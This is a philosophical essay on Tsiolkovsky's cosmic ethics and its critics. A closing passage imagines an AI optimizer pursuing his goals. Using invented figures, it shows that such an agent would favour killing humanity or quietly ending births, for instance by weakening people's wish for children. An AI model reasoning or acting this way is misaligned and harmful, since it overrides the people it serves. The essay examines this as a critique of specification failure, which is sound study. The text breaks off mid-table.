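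In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit offered another way to weaken the objection. He argued that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, which hold to different degrees. If so, the boundaries between lives are less deep than we think, and it may matter less whether a benefit goes to the person who bore the burden. But the connections within a life are then less deep too, and Parfit saw that we might instead conclude that a man's happiness at fifty cannot fully make up for what he suffered as a child. That would be worse for Tsiolkovsky, who relies on future happiness to make up for present pain.

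Compensating someone for taking what is theirs does not always justify taking it. If someone takes your old car without asking and leaves a better one, you have gained, but you can reasonably complain that the old car was not theirs to take.

### When death is a gift

Tsiolkovsky thought death was not only harmless but good. In "Calm and Joy" (1920), he calls life on Earth a losing ticket in a cosmic lottery where winning tickets are billions of times more common, and he says that death gives us another draw. In "The Joy of Death" (1933), he calls death a reward and an immeasurable happiness, and asks what we can fear if the worst thing on Earth is an unimaginable joy.

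We can work out how much an atom would gain from an early death. Suppose a woman has *r* years left, with an average welfare of *w* per year, and that perfect beings live at a level of *b*. If she lives on, her atom will have *r* years at *w* before its perfect lives begin. If she dies today, the perfect lives seem to begin at once. At any later point in its experience, the atom will then be ahead by

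*r*(*b* − *w*).

With 30 years left, *w* = 2 and *b* = 10, she gains 240. If she is very happy, with *w* = 9, she still gains 30. Death therefore benefits everyone whose life is less than perfect, which on his account includes every human who has ever lived.

It seems to follow that a painless murderer benefits his victim. Tsiolkovsky did not want this conclusion. In "Calm and Joy" he would not kill even a criminal who attacks people like a wolf or a mad dog, and *New Ethics* forbids all killing. But the reasons he gives there, that courts make mistakes and that people fear a violent death, do not apply to secretly and painlessly killing a hermit whom nobody will miss.

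The grief of survivors gives him another reason, but his own advice weakens it. In 1920 he advises readers not to become attached to their children, relatives and friends in an "animal" way, because this attachment makes us suffer when they die. He recommends loving truth and humanity more, since these are hard to lose. The more closely people followed this advice, the less harm a murder would do to anyone.

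Tsiolkovsky could try to avoid the conclusion by pointing out that, on his own account, an atom stays in a body for only a few days. Then *r* is a few days rather than 30 years, and a murder hardly benefits the atom. But it hardly harms the atom either, and because he recognises no other lasting subject that it could harm, his calculation leaves out the woman's loss of 30 years.

Suicide raises the same problem. Tsiolkovsky does not mention it in any of these essays, although he had lost a son to it. He comes closest in "Science and Faith", where he asks whether promising everyone the same happy future might encourage crime, debauchery and laziness. He answers that bad actions bring their own punishment. In this life people kill or imprison a murderer, nobody believes a liar, and an idler goes hungry. In the next life we all suffer from our past mistakes because they have delayed perfection.

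The first part of this answer gives no reason against suicide, since a person who dies escapes the natural consequences in this life. The second part gives some people a reason to live, because they can still help to perfect the world. But by Tsiolkovsky's reckoning, their next life will probably begin millions of years from now, and one person's help will make hardly any difference to it. Someone in great pain who can help nobody has no such reason. In 1920 he advises people to bear unavoidable griefs because calm or contentment will follow, but only if they are strong enough to bear them.

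Other thinkers who promised a happy afterlife saw that the promise could encourage suicide, and they prohibited it. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates says that a philosopher should welcome death but not kill himself, because human beings belong to the gods. Cicero repeats a story that a young man called Cleombrotus, who had suffered no misfortune, read the *Phaedo* and took his own life. Augustine remarks in *The City of God* that if we could rightly kill ourselves to avoid future sins, the best time would be just after baptism, and he regards this as madness. Tsiolkovsky had no divine command to appeal to in forbidding suicide.

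In a 1934 note, Tsiolkovsky predicted that joy would lengthen the lives of those who believed his teaching. He thought that the fear of death shortens life, because grief concentrates the body's forces on itself and deprives the other organs of blood. His prediction is psychologically plausible, since someone who stops fearing death need not start wanting it. But it is odd for him to count a longer life on Earth as a benefit if it only postpones an immeasurable happiness, and he seems to have valued ordinary human life more than his theory allowed.

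### Nobody agreed to it

The victims of a clearing do not consent to it. For animals this may not matter much, because they cannot consent to anything. A vet may put down a dying dog without its consent, as long as there is good evidence that death is best for the dog.

Tsiolkovsky does not limit clearing to animals, and rational beings are a different matter. In the 1921 essay, visitors hold a "trial" on an unhappy planet, but he does not describe anyone speaking for the inhabitants. He could say that they would agree if they understood their true interests as atoms. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out, in a 1973 article on Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have agreed to sell you a painting last week, you may not take it today for the same price.

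He could also say that people refuse only because they wrongly believe that death is the end. In *Love for Oneself*, he compares superstitious people to the sick and the insane. But he concludes that we should treat them with mercy and enlighten them very slowly, and that if they prove incurable we can only look after them. This seems a better way to treat people who do not believe in immortal atoms than killing them for their own good.

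Tsiolkovsky writes in "Science and Faith" that it would be ridiculous and mad to consider his conclusions unconditionally true. In his 1934 note he says that all the wise men of the past were deluded and that he probably is too, but he is sure that his ideas harm nobody. They may well be harmless as a comfort to the dying, but they would do harm if someone killed people because of them.

Uncertainty alone may not stop such a person. Suppose he gives Tsiolkovsky's theory a probability of *p*. If it is true, killing the woman in the earlier example gains her *r*(*b* − *w*). If it is false, she loses *r* good years worth *rw*. The expected gain is

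*p* · *r*(*b* − *w*) − (1 − *p*) · *rw* = *r*(*pb* − *w*),

which is positive whenever *p* > *w*/*b*. If perfect lives are twice as good as hers, he must think the theory more likely than not. If they are ten times as good, he needs to give it only slightly more than a 10% chance. The more splendid the promised life, the less evidence he needs. The people most at risk would be those whose present lives are barely worth living.

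One could reasonably reply that he has no right to gamble with someone else's life, whatever the odds. Any such choice should be hers. She also loses very little by waiting if Tsiolkovsky was right, since she will have infinitely many perfect lives anyway, but if Tsiolkovsky was wrong, killing her takes away everything she has.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Karl Popper proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all, rather than the greatest happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart answered him in a short reply, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which asks us to imagine a ruler with a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so if only reducing suffering mattered, the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. On that view,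 this "benevolent world-exploder" would be the saviour of mankind, but Smart thought he would obviously be wicked.

Smart adds that on this view a painless murder benefits its victim, and it is irrational to mourn out of sympathy for him. He notes that religious people sometimes come close to this attitude because they believe the dead enjoy the bliss of heaven. Tsiolkovsky comes closer to it than they do, because he expected the same bliss for every atom.

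Popper answered that he had never meant the principle as a test of right action, only as one of several rules of thumb for public policy. Toby Ord recounts this exchange in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* and applies the objection to a family member. He says that, for a negative utilitarian, your mother's death would be roughly as good for her as living out her days in constant bliss, free of all suffering. Ord considers this absurd, but Tsiolkovsky would have accepted something like it as literally true and hoped it would comfort people.

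Smart explains that the exploder is wicked because he destroys a great deal of future happiness. Tsiolkovsky can escape this part of the objection because he wants to refill the world with happy beings. Refilling it might even appeal to a strict negative utilitarian because, as Knutsson points out, creatures that suffer could evolve again if all sentient life on Earth died. Tsiolkovsky had made the same argument against extinction in the *Ethics*, and in 1921 he has the settlers post a guard to prevent the return of "mad" life. If the settlers never suffered themselves, a guarded planet would carry less risk of future suffering than an empty one.

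However, Smart's exploder and Tsiolkovsky's settlers do the same thing to the people who are already there, and the two plans differ only in what happens afterwards. So Tsiolkovsky avoids one objection but faces another. Knutsson quotes Dale Jamieson's 1984 observation that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people replace them.

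Knutsson extends this to two further cases. In one, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with others whose total welfare is slightly greater. In the other, the world is already a paradise without suffering, but someone could kill its inhabitants and replace them with slightly happier beings. Traditional utilitarians seem to have to approve of the killing in both cases. He concludes that they cannot use Smart's example as a reason to prefer their theory to negative utilitarianism. He also thinks killing to prevent something terrible, as in war or the mercy killing of an injured animal, is easier to excuse than killing to make room for more happiness.

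Tsiolkovsky's 1935 answer contains both kinds of reason. The more excusable one is his claim that clearing a planet stops millions of years of agony. To justify clearing a planet whose inhabitants were already fairly happy, he would need the less excusable one, his claim that the new life is millions of times better.

A replacement need not involve killing. Knutsson translates a 2016 passage in which the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö hopes that humanity will one day step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and imagines a night sky in which every twinkling light is a blissful robot. This closely resembles Tsiolkovsky's universe of inhabited suns. Knutsson adds that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never favoured killing people to bring about such a replacement, and may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind.

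### Helping, changing or ending wild animals

Philosophers now take the suffering of wild animals seriously, and some propose to act on it. Their main evidence is the number of offspring that animals have. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs and the population is stable, on average two of her young will live to replace their parents and the other 1,998 (99.9%) will die before then. Knutsson cites Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) and Oscar Horta (2010) for the argument that wild animals' lives are generally bad because so many die young. This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because many of the young die as eggs or very small larvae, which may feel nothing. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the mathematical model Ng had used in 1995, and they no longer claimed the model showed that suffering must outweigh enjoyment.

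Horta mainly argues for helping the animals that exist, when we can do so without causing greater harm. Since 1978, for example, European governments have put out rabies vaccine bait for foxes, and have almost eliminated the disease from western and central Europe. They did this chiefly to protect people and their pets, but the vaccine also spared foxes a horrible death. The deprivation account supports such work, since a vaccinated fox keeps the future it would have lost to rabies.

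David Pearce wants to change animals genetically. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) and later essays, he argues that biotechnology could eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life, with contraception to keep populations from outgrowing their food. Like Tsiolkovsky, he hopes for a world without suffering, but in Pearce's version the descendants of today's animals could still be animals and would not need to be rational to belong in it. Genetic engineering might also be much faster than evolution, which would remove Tsiolkovsky's main reason for preferring to eliminate animals.

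In "The Meat Eaters" (2010), Jeff McMahan argues that we would have a moral reason to gradually replace carnivorous species with herbivorous ones if we could do so without an ecological disaster that did more harm than good. He stresses that we do not know enough to try this now. His reason is the suffering that predators cause their prey, so it gives him no grounds for phasing out peaceful sheep or contented dogs, as Tsiolkovsky would also have done.

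People have already come close to ending one species by a method Tsiolkovsky would have recognised. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. From the 1950s, American scientists released huge numbers of sterilised males, and because females usually mate only once, most of their eggs did not hatch. By the early 2000s this had cleared the fly from North and Central America as far south as Panama, though it has since spread back to Mexico. Engineers could now try to eradicate the whole species with genes that spread infertility.

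Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues considered this case in "Deliberate Extinction by Genome Modification" (*Science*, 2025) and concluded that deliberately destroying a species might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. The screwworm is a good candidate because it causes agony to so many other animals, and because sterile mating deprives no living fly of its future. Very few species do comparable harm, but Tsiolkovsky's programme would end nearly all species.

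## How Russian and Western scholars have judged the doctrine

Tsiolkovsky's ethics drew little judgment in his lifetime because hardly anyone had read it. Siddiqi found no published comment on the philosophical works in the Soviet media of the 1920s and 1930s, although writers could still openly discuss telepathy and the search for immortality. I. Merkulov's entry on Tsiolkovsky in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* (1934), which Vera Alekseeva (2007) reprints in *K. E. Tsiolkovsky: The Philosophy of Cosmism*, does mention his work on philosophy. Merkulov lists *The Cause of the Cosmos* between a work on light and one on the formation of the solar system, but doesn't explain its argument.

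### How the hero lost his philosophy

After the Second World War, the Soviet state made Tsiolkovsky a national symbol. The historian Gely Salakhutdinov (2000), who attacks the whole legend in *The Splendour and Poverty of K. E. Tsiolkovsky*, thinks its origins lie in Tsiolkovsky's 1921 pension. In his account, the Communist Party watched over Tsiolkovsky's image because Lenin had signed the pension decree, and it became dangerous to criticise him.

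Editors published Tsiolkovsky's mathematical work in many volumes but mostly avoided his reasons for wanting to go into space. In 1959 a writer in the popular magazine *Nauka i zhizn* ("Science and Life") presented him as a leader of atheism. A study of his philosophy from the same year concluded that he would have fully accepted dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, if he had lived longer. In 1970 Mikhail Tikhonravov, one of the architects of the space programme, lectured on Tsiolkovsky and the future. He remarked in a footnote that the justification for occupying space was in some unpublished manuscripts, but Siddiqi points out that Tsiolkovsky had published a good deal of it himself.

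Censorship does not explain all of this silence. Siddiqi mentions that two standard histories of Russian philosophy from around 1950, by Vasily Zenkovsky and Nikolai Lossky, leave Tsiolkovsky out. Both men were émigrés, beyond the control of Soviet editors, and Lossky was a panpsychist of a kind, so he had reason to be interested in Tsiolkovsky's ideas. Probably neither man had seen the booklets.

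The philosophy became better known through the Tsiolkovsky Readings, an annual conference that began in Kaluga in 1966 and attracted mystics as well as historians. In 1981, the year "The Cosmic Philosophy" first appeared in print, the poet Yevgeny Yevtushenko's novel *Wild Berries* brought these ideas to a wide public. Fuller editions followed from the mid-1980s, but the *Ethics* came out only in 2001, and the archive went online seven years later. Even so, the American historian James Andrews's biography of Tsiolkovsky, *Red Cosmos* (2009), does not mention the cosmic philosophy, according to Hagemeister.

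### The case against

Nikolai Gavryushin, who began giving papers on Tsiolkovsky's philosophy at the Kaluga conference in 1970, became one of that philosophy's severest critics. His best-known article, titled in English "The Cosmic Route to 'Eternal Bliss': K. E. Tsiolkovskii and the Mythology of Technocracy", appeared in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy") in 1992, a few pages before the text of *The Living Universe*. Hagemeister cites it for the view that cosmism is a "technocratic pseudo-religion". Gavryushin seems to mean that Tsiolkovsky promises what religions promise, but expects engineers and expert rulers to provide it. This is largely right about *Scientific Ethics*, where perfect beings provide heaven and decide who enters it.

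Hagemeister writes that Tsiolkovsky's belief in progress had "monstrous consequences". If the universe must contain no trace of suffering or unreason, then everything that suffers or lacks reason must be eliminated, including some human beings. The criticism still applies even though Tsiolkovsky wanted to sterilise imperfect people rather than kill them. Hagemeister ends by observing that these fantasies appeared at the start of a century in which totalitarian doctrines of universal salvation came to power. That is true, but it is only a resemblance, because the booklets had too few readers to have helped any dictator.

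Siddiqi quotes the most damaging passage, from a version of the *Ethics* that he dates to 1918. In it, Tsiolkovsky says he does not want to live the life of "a negro or an Indian", and concludes that the good of every atom, even a Papuan's, requires the lowest races to die out. This is his usual argument from self-love, with a racist premise about whose lives are bad. Tsiolkovsky later remarked that he had moved on from the *Ethics*, which may cover this passage, but he did not mention it specifically.

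Salakhutdinov makes the broadest attack. He says that communists divided people by class and fascists by race, but Tsiolkovsky went further by dividing everyone into better and worse. He sums up Tsiolkovsky's "true self-love" as killing your neighbour humanely, by castration. He considers life and freedom the main components of happiness, and argues that Tsiolkovsky sacrificed both for a happiness that begins only at death.

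Salakhutdinov is combative. In his chapter on method, he argues that the heroes of *The Three Musketeers* were really an organised criminal gang, because they broke the commandments that all the great religions share. He is also careless in places. He accuses Tsiolkovsky of wanting to banish human "rejects" to space, but in the passage he quotes, Tsiolkovsky says that selection will become stricter and that the surplus population will then settle the solar system, so the settlers would be people who had passed the selection. Salakhutdinov also claims that some totalitarian regimes later developed Tsiolkovsky's idea, which implies that Tsiolkovsky influenced them, but he doesn't demonstrate this.

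Salakhutdinov's warning about Tsiolkovsky's praise of death is better. He thinks the praise is dangerous because some readers may believe it on the authority of a great man. This danger grew as the state exaggerated Tsiolkovsky's greatness as a scientist. Salakhutdinov had a much smaller audience, since his own book had a print run of 100 copies.

### The case for

V. V. Kaziutinsky (2003) answered such critics in *The Cosmic Philosophy of K. E. Tsiolkovsky: For and Against*, an article in the popular-science journal *Zemlya i Vselennaya* ("Earth and Universe"). He does not name the people who had called Tsiolkovsky a "cosmic fascist", though Salakhutdinov's comparison had appeared only three years earlier. He admits that the eugenics repels him too, but gives several reasons not to condemn the whole system for it.

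One defence of Tsiolkovsky is that the critics take the passages on elimination out of context. He thought that everything subject to selection would eventually be born again in a better form, so he regarded selection as a benefit to it. This defence describes his motive accurately, but it can justify the policy only if atoms live again, which Kaziutinsky doesn't believe. He calls the atoms "mythical" and makes a complaint as serious as any of Hagemeister's, that Tsiolkovsky denies human beings the right to be persons and orders them to serve the atoms' bliss.

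He also asks why anyone should fight these ideas as if they were a living enemy, when they were typical of the 1920s and are now mainly of archival interest. But later in the article he says that Tsiolkovsky's ideas for improving the human race partly agree with modern projects to engineer genes, treat hereditary disease and extend life. If so, their interest is not merely archival. Treating a child's hereditary disease is also very different from forbidding her parents to have her.

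Kaziutinsky's most useful point is that Tsiolkovsky's philosophy is full of "antinomies", meaning pairs of claims that exclude each other. He cites a list of duties in which Tsiolkovsky tells rational beings to let animals and "unsuccessful" people die out, but also to show mercy to everything imperfect. These demands are less contradictory than Kaziutinsky thinks, since one can be kind to people while preventing them from having descendants. Compulsory sterilisation would be a better example, because it breaks Tsiolkovsky's own rule against coercion.

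Kaziutinsky reports two other Russian judgements. L. V. Leskov thought the ethics was meant for people of the distant future, and that they should be the ones to assess it. But if those people had followed it, only descendants of people the selectors approved would be left to assess it. V. M. Mapelman found most of Tsiolkovsky's recommendations morally unattractive because they describe a power that relies on science to decide what to create or destroy, and confuses truth with goodness. She had co-edited the 2001 edition that contains the *Ethics*, so ignorance or hostility can't explain her judgement.

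Alekseeva is more sympathetic. She thinks cosmism can turn rivalry into cooperation and enmity into understanding, because a "citizen of the Universe" who feels part of something infinite is hardly capable of aggression. She finds principles of self-improvement in Tsiolkovsky, not ready-made solutions, and says we should try to change ourselves before we design a future society.

This is hard to accept given Tsiolkovsky's own writings. His perfect beings clear other planets of life because they know they are citizens of the universe. He also left exact instructions, including the size of each community and how to count its votes. Her emphasis on self-improvement may be a good way to use his work today, but we learn little from it about what he wanted.

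Valery Demin published a popular biography of Tsiolkovsky in 2005. According to Alekseeva, he considered cosmism both a body of knowledge and a special way of feeling the universe, which could be scientific, emotional or philosophical. Tsiolkovsky claimed to have deduced his rules about who may have children from his view of matter, and he repeated them for decades, but Demin's account of cosmism can make them seem incidental. Hagemeister considers Russian popular biographies of Tsiolkovsky, including Demin's, highly idealised.

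### How totalitarian it was

*Anti-Utopia in the Works of K. E. Tsiolkovsky's Contemporaries*, an article for the centenary of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, compares Tsiolkovsky's essay "The Ideal Order of Life" with the novel's totalitarian One State. Zamyatin wrote the book in 1920–21, a few years after the essay. One of its characters is forbidden to have a child because she is ten centimetres too short for the "Maternal Norm". Her countrymen are building a spaceship to carry reason and happiness to the inhabitants of other planets, by force if they refuse. Zamyatin's satire of controlled reproduction and of expansion into space is close to what Tsiolkovsky seriously proposed.

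But their politics differ. The citizens of the One State re-elect their ruler every year by a unanimous show of hands, and the state executes dissenters. Tsiolkovsky wanted secret ballots, the right of expelled representatives to stand again, and no death penalty. "Totalitarian" describes his plan for controlling reproduction much better than his system of government. He doesn't seem to have noticed that a community with the power to forbid its members to have children could easily frighten them into voting as it wished.

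Scholars have paid little attention to this subject. Kaziutinsky called Tsiolkovsky's social utopias the least developed part of the field. T. B. Karulina, in *The Problem of the Ideal Society in the Cosmic Philosophy of K. E. Tsiolkovsky* (2024), still says that scholars have hardly discussed his plans for an ideal society, and she thinks studying them will help us understand his ideas as a single system. Her view supports critics who treat selection as central to his philosophy, because if his ideas form a system, an admirer cannot simply keep the parts about space and ignore the parts about births.

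### What Zabolotsky could not accept

The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky raised a more basic objection while Tsiolkovsky was still alive. He read the booklets avidly and wrote to Tsiolkovsky twice in January 1932. Siddiqi says that Zabolotsky left very little evidence of what he took from them, but he explained his objection in the second letter. He could not see why his life should begin again after his death. His atoms might enter better organisms, but they would never again combine to form him. Tsiolkovsky therefore seemed to be promising happiness to our atoms rather than to us. Zabolotsky supposed that Tsiolkovsky really felt he was a state made up of atoms, whereas his correspondents could not help feeling that each of them was a single, indivisible being.

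Locke and Leibniz would have made this objection too, and it is difficult to answer. It is especially telling coming from Zabolotsky, who liked much of the philosophy. According to Hagemeister, he also called himself a monist and did not separate spirit from matter. But he hoped to make animals more human and to reconcile people with nature, whereas Tsiolkovsky wanted animals to disappear. One can therefore believe that all nature is a single living substance without concluding that most of it should be eliminated.

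### Materialism or religion

Salakhutdinov found one work in which Tsiolkovsky calls himself "the purest materialist" on page 4 but says on page 48 that he is not a materialist, because materialism drives people to despair. Salakhutdinov concludes that Tsiolkovsky was a believer at heart who replaced God with the Universe and its Will. He cites a 1915 essay, "God the Merciful", in which Tsiolkovsky calls God the cause of matter and its laws. This is good evidence that Tsiolkovsky believed in a creator. Salakhutdinov also mentions that Tsiolkovsky attended the cathedral on the tsar's official days and prepared for communion every four years, but this is weak evidence of belief, since the state expected its schoolteachers to go to church.

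Kaziutinsky, who defends Tsiolkovsky, agrees that the philosophy is religious. He calls it a new version of the "doctrine of salvation" and finds it strange that other scholars put it in the scientific branch of cosmism. A Christian would find obedience to higher beings all over the cosmos pagan, and a materialist would find it superstitious. Tsiolkovsky knew he had offended believers, since he printed their letters of protest at the back of his booklets. Kaziutinsky mainly admires the metaphysics. He thinks some of its ideas, such as an infinite universe containing many smaller ones, anticipated modern cosmology.

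It is less clear that the religion was occult. Hagemeister cites the writer Viktor Shklovsky, who recalled Tsiolkovsky admitting in the 1930s that he often talked to angels. But Shklovsky published this about thirty years later, in 1966, and Tsiolkovsky often used "angel" for any advanced inhabitant of space. Hagemeister also objects that, in her 320-page book, Alekseeva ignores the influence of Theosophy. She does mention the Theosophist Blavatsky in her opening survey, but places her in a mystical branch of cosmism and Tsiolkovsky in a separate scientific one. This division makes it easy to overlook what he might have learned from the Theosophists in Kaluga.

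Tsiolkovsky believed that only matter exists. He used this materialism as people use a religion, to console the dying and to tell the living what they owe to a higher power, and neither use requires secret knowledge.

### Whether the philosophy built the rockets

The American literary scholar Michael Holquist wrote in 1985 that Tsiolkovsky's scientific achievements were "exercises in applied philosophy", and that there would have been no Soviet space programme without him. Hagemeister agrees on the first point, saying that the calculations "emanated from" the philosophy.

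Salakhutdinov sees a difficulty for this view, because atoms in Tsiolkovsky's philosophy wander through the universe by themselves, so nobody needs a rocket to reach a happy life elsewhere. One could reply that people need rockets to clear other planets of imperfect life and to use the Sun's energy. But if older civilisations have already perfected almost the whole universe, humans can add very little. The philosophy gives people a weaker reason to travel into space than the wish to survive when the Sun dies, which Tsiolkovsky also gave as a reason.

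Even if Holquist's other claim is true, it does not make the philosophy a cause of the space programme, because engineers could use Tsiolkovsky's equations without knowing why he wanted them. Siddiqi shows that this is probably what happened. He found nothing in the works of the early rocket engineers, including Sergei Korolev, who later directed the programme, to suggest that they knew of the philosophy. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, credited a popular book by Yakov Perelman with setting him on the right path. After the Soviet Union fell, veterans of the programme published hundreds of memoirs, many very critical of the state. These veterans no longer had much reason to hide a mystical motive, but none of them hinted at one.

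Tikhonravov's footnote does show that by 1970 at least one leading engineer knew that Tsiolkovsky had written some kind of justification for settling space. But this was thirteen years after Sputnik, and he apparently thought that nobody had published it.

### Thirty-one cosmists

Writers often present Tsiolkovsky as a leader of "Russian cosmism", a school that supposedly began with Fedorov. The Conversation describes it as a movement that emerged almost 150 years ago. Hagemeister calls it an "invention of a tradition" from the late Soviet period, and Siddiqi agrees. One of the first known uses of the term is in a 1970 encyclopedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. The literary scholar Svetlana Semenova and others then used it to promote Fedorov, and the literature on cosmism grew enormously in the 1990s.

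Gavryushin helped to spread the name "Russian Cosmism" before he turned against it. His first published paper on Tsiolkovsky's philosophy, in 1972, was titled "From the History of Russian Cosmism". In 1993 he published "Was There a 'Russian Cosmism'?", in which, according to Hagemeister, he compared it to a Trojan horse with occultists and heretics inside.

The "Biocosmists" were a group of anarchists and poets in the early 1920s. They announced a programme to resurrect Lenin when he died, and soon broke up. Hagemeister says Tsiolkovsky called himself a biocosmist, but his source is a journalist's article from 1939. Siddiqi says Tsiolkovsky never used the word "cosmist". Neither scholar counts him as a member of the group.

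A school can be real even if it was named later. The Presocratics never called themselves that, but they read and answered one another. Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov did not engage with each other in this way. Kaziutinsky finds it curious that Tsiolkovsky cited no Russian philosopher.

Alekseeva, who accepts the label "Russian cosmism", admits that scholars disagree about how to divide the movement. The branches she describes contain 31 people, among them the Orthodox priest Pavel Florensky, the revolutionary Nikolai Morozov, Zabolotsky and Blavatsky. She also quotes a definition by O. D. Kurakina that would make the movement a thousand years old. A category this broad may be useful for an anthology, but we cannot infer from it what any of its members believed about killing, birth or death.

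The label also has a political use. In 1998 Leskov argued in *Zemlya i Vselennaya* that a tradition with Tsiolkovsky at its centre could be the basis of Russia's national revival. Hordecki (2022), in *Potencjał ideologiczny kosmizmu rosyjskiego* ("The Ideological Potential of Russian Cosmism"), attributes growing interest in the cosmists partly to the hope that their myths will motivate people. Hordecki adds that some use them to support the belief that Russia has a unique relationship with the universe. Tsiolkovsky is an awkward choice, since he wanted a single government for all humanity and expected humanity to give way to something better.

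## What a powerful agent with these values would do

Tsiolkovsky gave living beings the power to carry out his ethics. In *Scientific Ethics*, the presidents of planets and solar systems are the best members of a perfect species, not machines. A machine would be a poor candidate on his theory, since he thought calculating machines do not feel. The comparison between his doctrine and artificial intelligence came later. The closest published argument, by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, concerns a modern movement also called cosmism, so a comparison with Tsiolkovsky himself has to start from his own texts.

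Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings resemble what AI researchers call an optimizer, an agent that chooses whatever action scores highest on a fixed goal. They have one overriding aim, enormous power and billions of years to use it. But an optimizer needs a precisely defined goal, and Tsiolkovsky never settled whether the aim was the least suffering, the highest average happiness or the largest number of perfect lives.

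### Three goals and six plans

Suppose an agent controls the Earth for the present generation and the next 1,000. Each generation has 10 billion humans and 90 billion animals, and all lives are equally long. These numbers and the ones in the tables are invented.

| Kind of life | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human today | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Animal today | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Human after medical advances | 81 | 1 | +80 |
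| Animal after medical advances | 21 | 1 | +20 |
| Perfected successor | 100 | 0 | +100 |

The Earth has room for 200 billion successors per generation, or 100 billion if they share it with humans and animals. The agent counts only what anyone feels from now on.

| Plan | Suffering (billions of units) | Average balance per life | Perfect lives (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 2,002,000 | −5 | 0 |
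| Improve later humans and animals, who share the Earth with successors | 102,000 | 63 | 100,000 |
| Let present life die out childless, then bring in successors | 2,000 | 99.9 | 200,000 |
| Let present life die out childless and leave the Earth empty | 2,000 | −5 | 0 |
| Kill everyone painlessly now and bring in successors | 0 | 100 | 200,200 |
| Kill everyone painlessly now and leave the Earth empty | 0 | none | 0 |

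If only suffering counts, the agent kills everyone at once. It is indifferent to whether successors follow, but if there were any chance that they would suffer, it would prefer an empty planet. This is the familiar world-destruction argument. Tsiolkovsky's main objection to extinction was that life would start again, but a machine that felt nothing could guard the empty planet and destroy each new bacterium for as long as the Sun lasted.

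If the goal is to raise average happiness, medical advances don't save us, because humans at +80, or even +99, would still lower an average of 100. If the goal is to maximize the number of perfect lives, our happiness makes no difference. We use space and energy that successors could use, so the agent would eliminate even a blissful human race unless it classed humans as perfect.

All three goals favour killing over waiting for natural deaths, but for two of them the advantage is tiny. Waiting reduces the number of perfect lives by only 0.1%, and the average by about the same share. If the future is long enough, a slight scruple about killing would make such an agent wait, but would not make it let us have children.

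### A rule against causing pain

Suppose the agent's designers add a rule that it must never cause pain. This permits painless killing, so they add a rule against killing too. The agent can still end the human race through childlessness. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and after 33 generations 8 billion people would have dwindled to

8 × 10⁹ / 2³³ ≈ 0.9,

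or less than one person. That would take about a thousand years. It needn't involve force either. South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each in 2024, and nobody was making them stop. An agent could encourage the same thing everywhere with good contraception, absorbing entertainment and charming artificial companions.

A rule against pain would forbid the agent to sterilise people by force, because involuntary childlessness is painful. Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings don't feel this pain because they have no parental instincts. The rule does not protect the desires that make a loss painful, so an agent might weaken people's wish for children before it took away their ability to have them.

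The designers could forbid extinction itself. The agent might then keep a few hundred humans in a comfortable reserve, much as Tsiolkovsky's future people keep the last land animals.

### Goals pursued literally

Nick Bostrom made this kind of failure widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it "perverse instantiation", in which an agent satisfies the stated goal in a way its designers would hate. In his examples, an agent told to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent grins, and one told to make us happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom also described "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent with a harmless-sounding goal turns everything within reach into equipment for achieving it.

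These examples are partly outdated because Bostrom was writing before modern language models, which can easily infer that people who want to be happy don't want electrodes in their brains. But a model may not always act on that inference.

Understanding Tsiolkovsky better would not help us much, because he wanted present humanity and the animals to end. An agent that took his words literally would also disappoint him. In *Love for Oneself* he called organisms happy if they do not suffer, and a planet of permanently sleeping creatures would meet that definition. An agent that minimized suffering might leave the universe empty, and one that maximized average happiness might leave it with a single inhabitant. He would have hated both outcomes, since he wanted every sun to have a population.

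Tsiolkovsky expected intelligence to lead everyone to the same values. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he writes that every mature mind agrees that an atom would be better off in a universe without evil, sorrow or imperfection. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, we can't assume that thinking hard would lead a powerful agent either to adopt Tsiolkovsky's aims or to reject them. OpenAI similarly says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but does not by itself determine how to trade one value against another.

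### The limits he set

In *Scientific Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky sets several limits on how his programme may be carried out on Earth. He demands that working people have complete freedom to speak, publish, assemble and do anything else that does no violence to others. (He leaves out the owners of capital because he counts capital as violent.) He thought everyone who is not violent should have a right to land, work or a post, so that no one depends on others for a living and has to flatter them. He thought society may restrain violent people but must never punish them or take revenge.

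We can add to these that in 1934 he allowed imperfect people a natural death, and that his higher beings are patient with nursery planets. He also set a limit on his own authority in the 1928 booklet on self-love. He wrote that our knowledge is a drop and our ignorance an ocean, and that until science improves, our conclusions will "probably be incomplete, even erroneous" (the Tsiolkovsky compilation's translation). He expected people in a hundred, a thousand or a million years to know better.

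An agent could treat each limit as a means to the goal and drop the limit when it stops being useful, or it could treat the limit as a binding rule, whatever the goal requires.

| Limit | As a means | As a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech for working people | Lasts while debate helps the agent find the truth | People can always object, but nobody has to listen |
| No revenge or punishment | Lasts unless deterrence would prevent more suffering | Rules out retribution, but not confinement or sterilisation |
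| A natural death for imperfect people | Lasts while killing gains little | Everyone alive is safe, but their line can still end |
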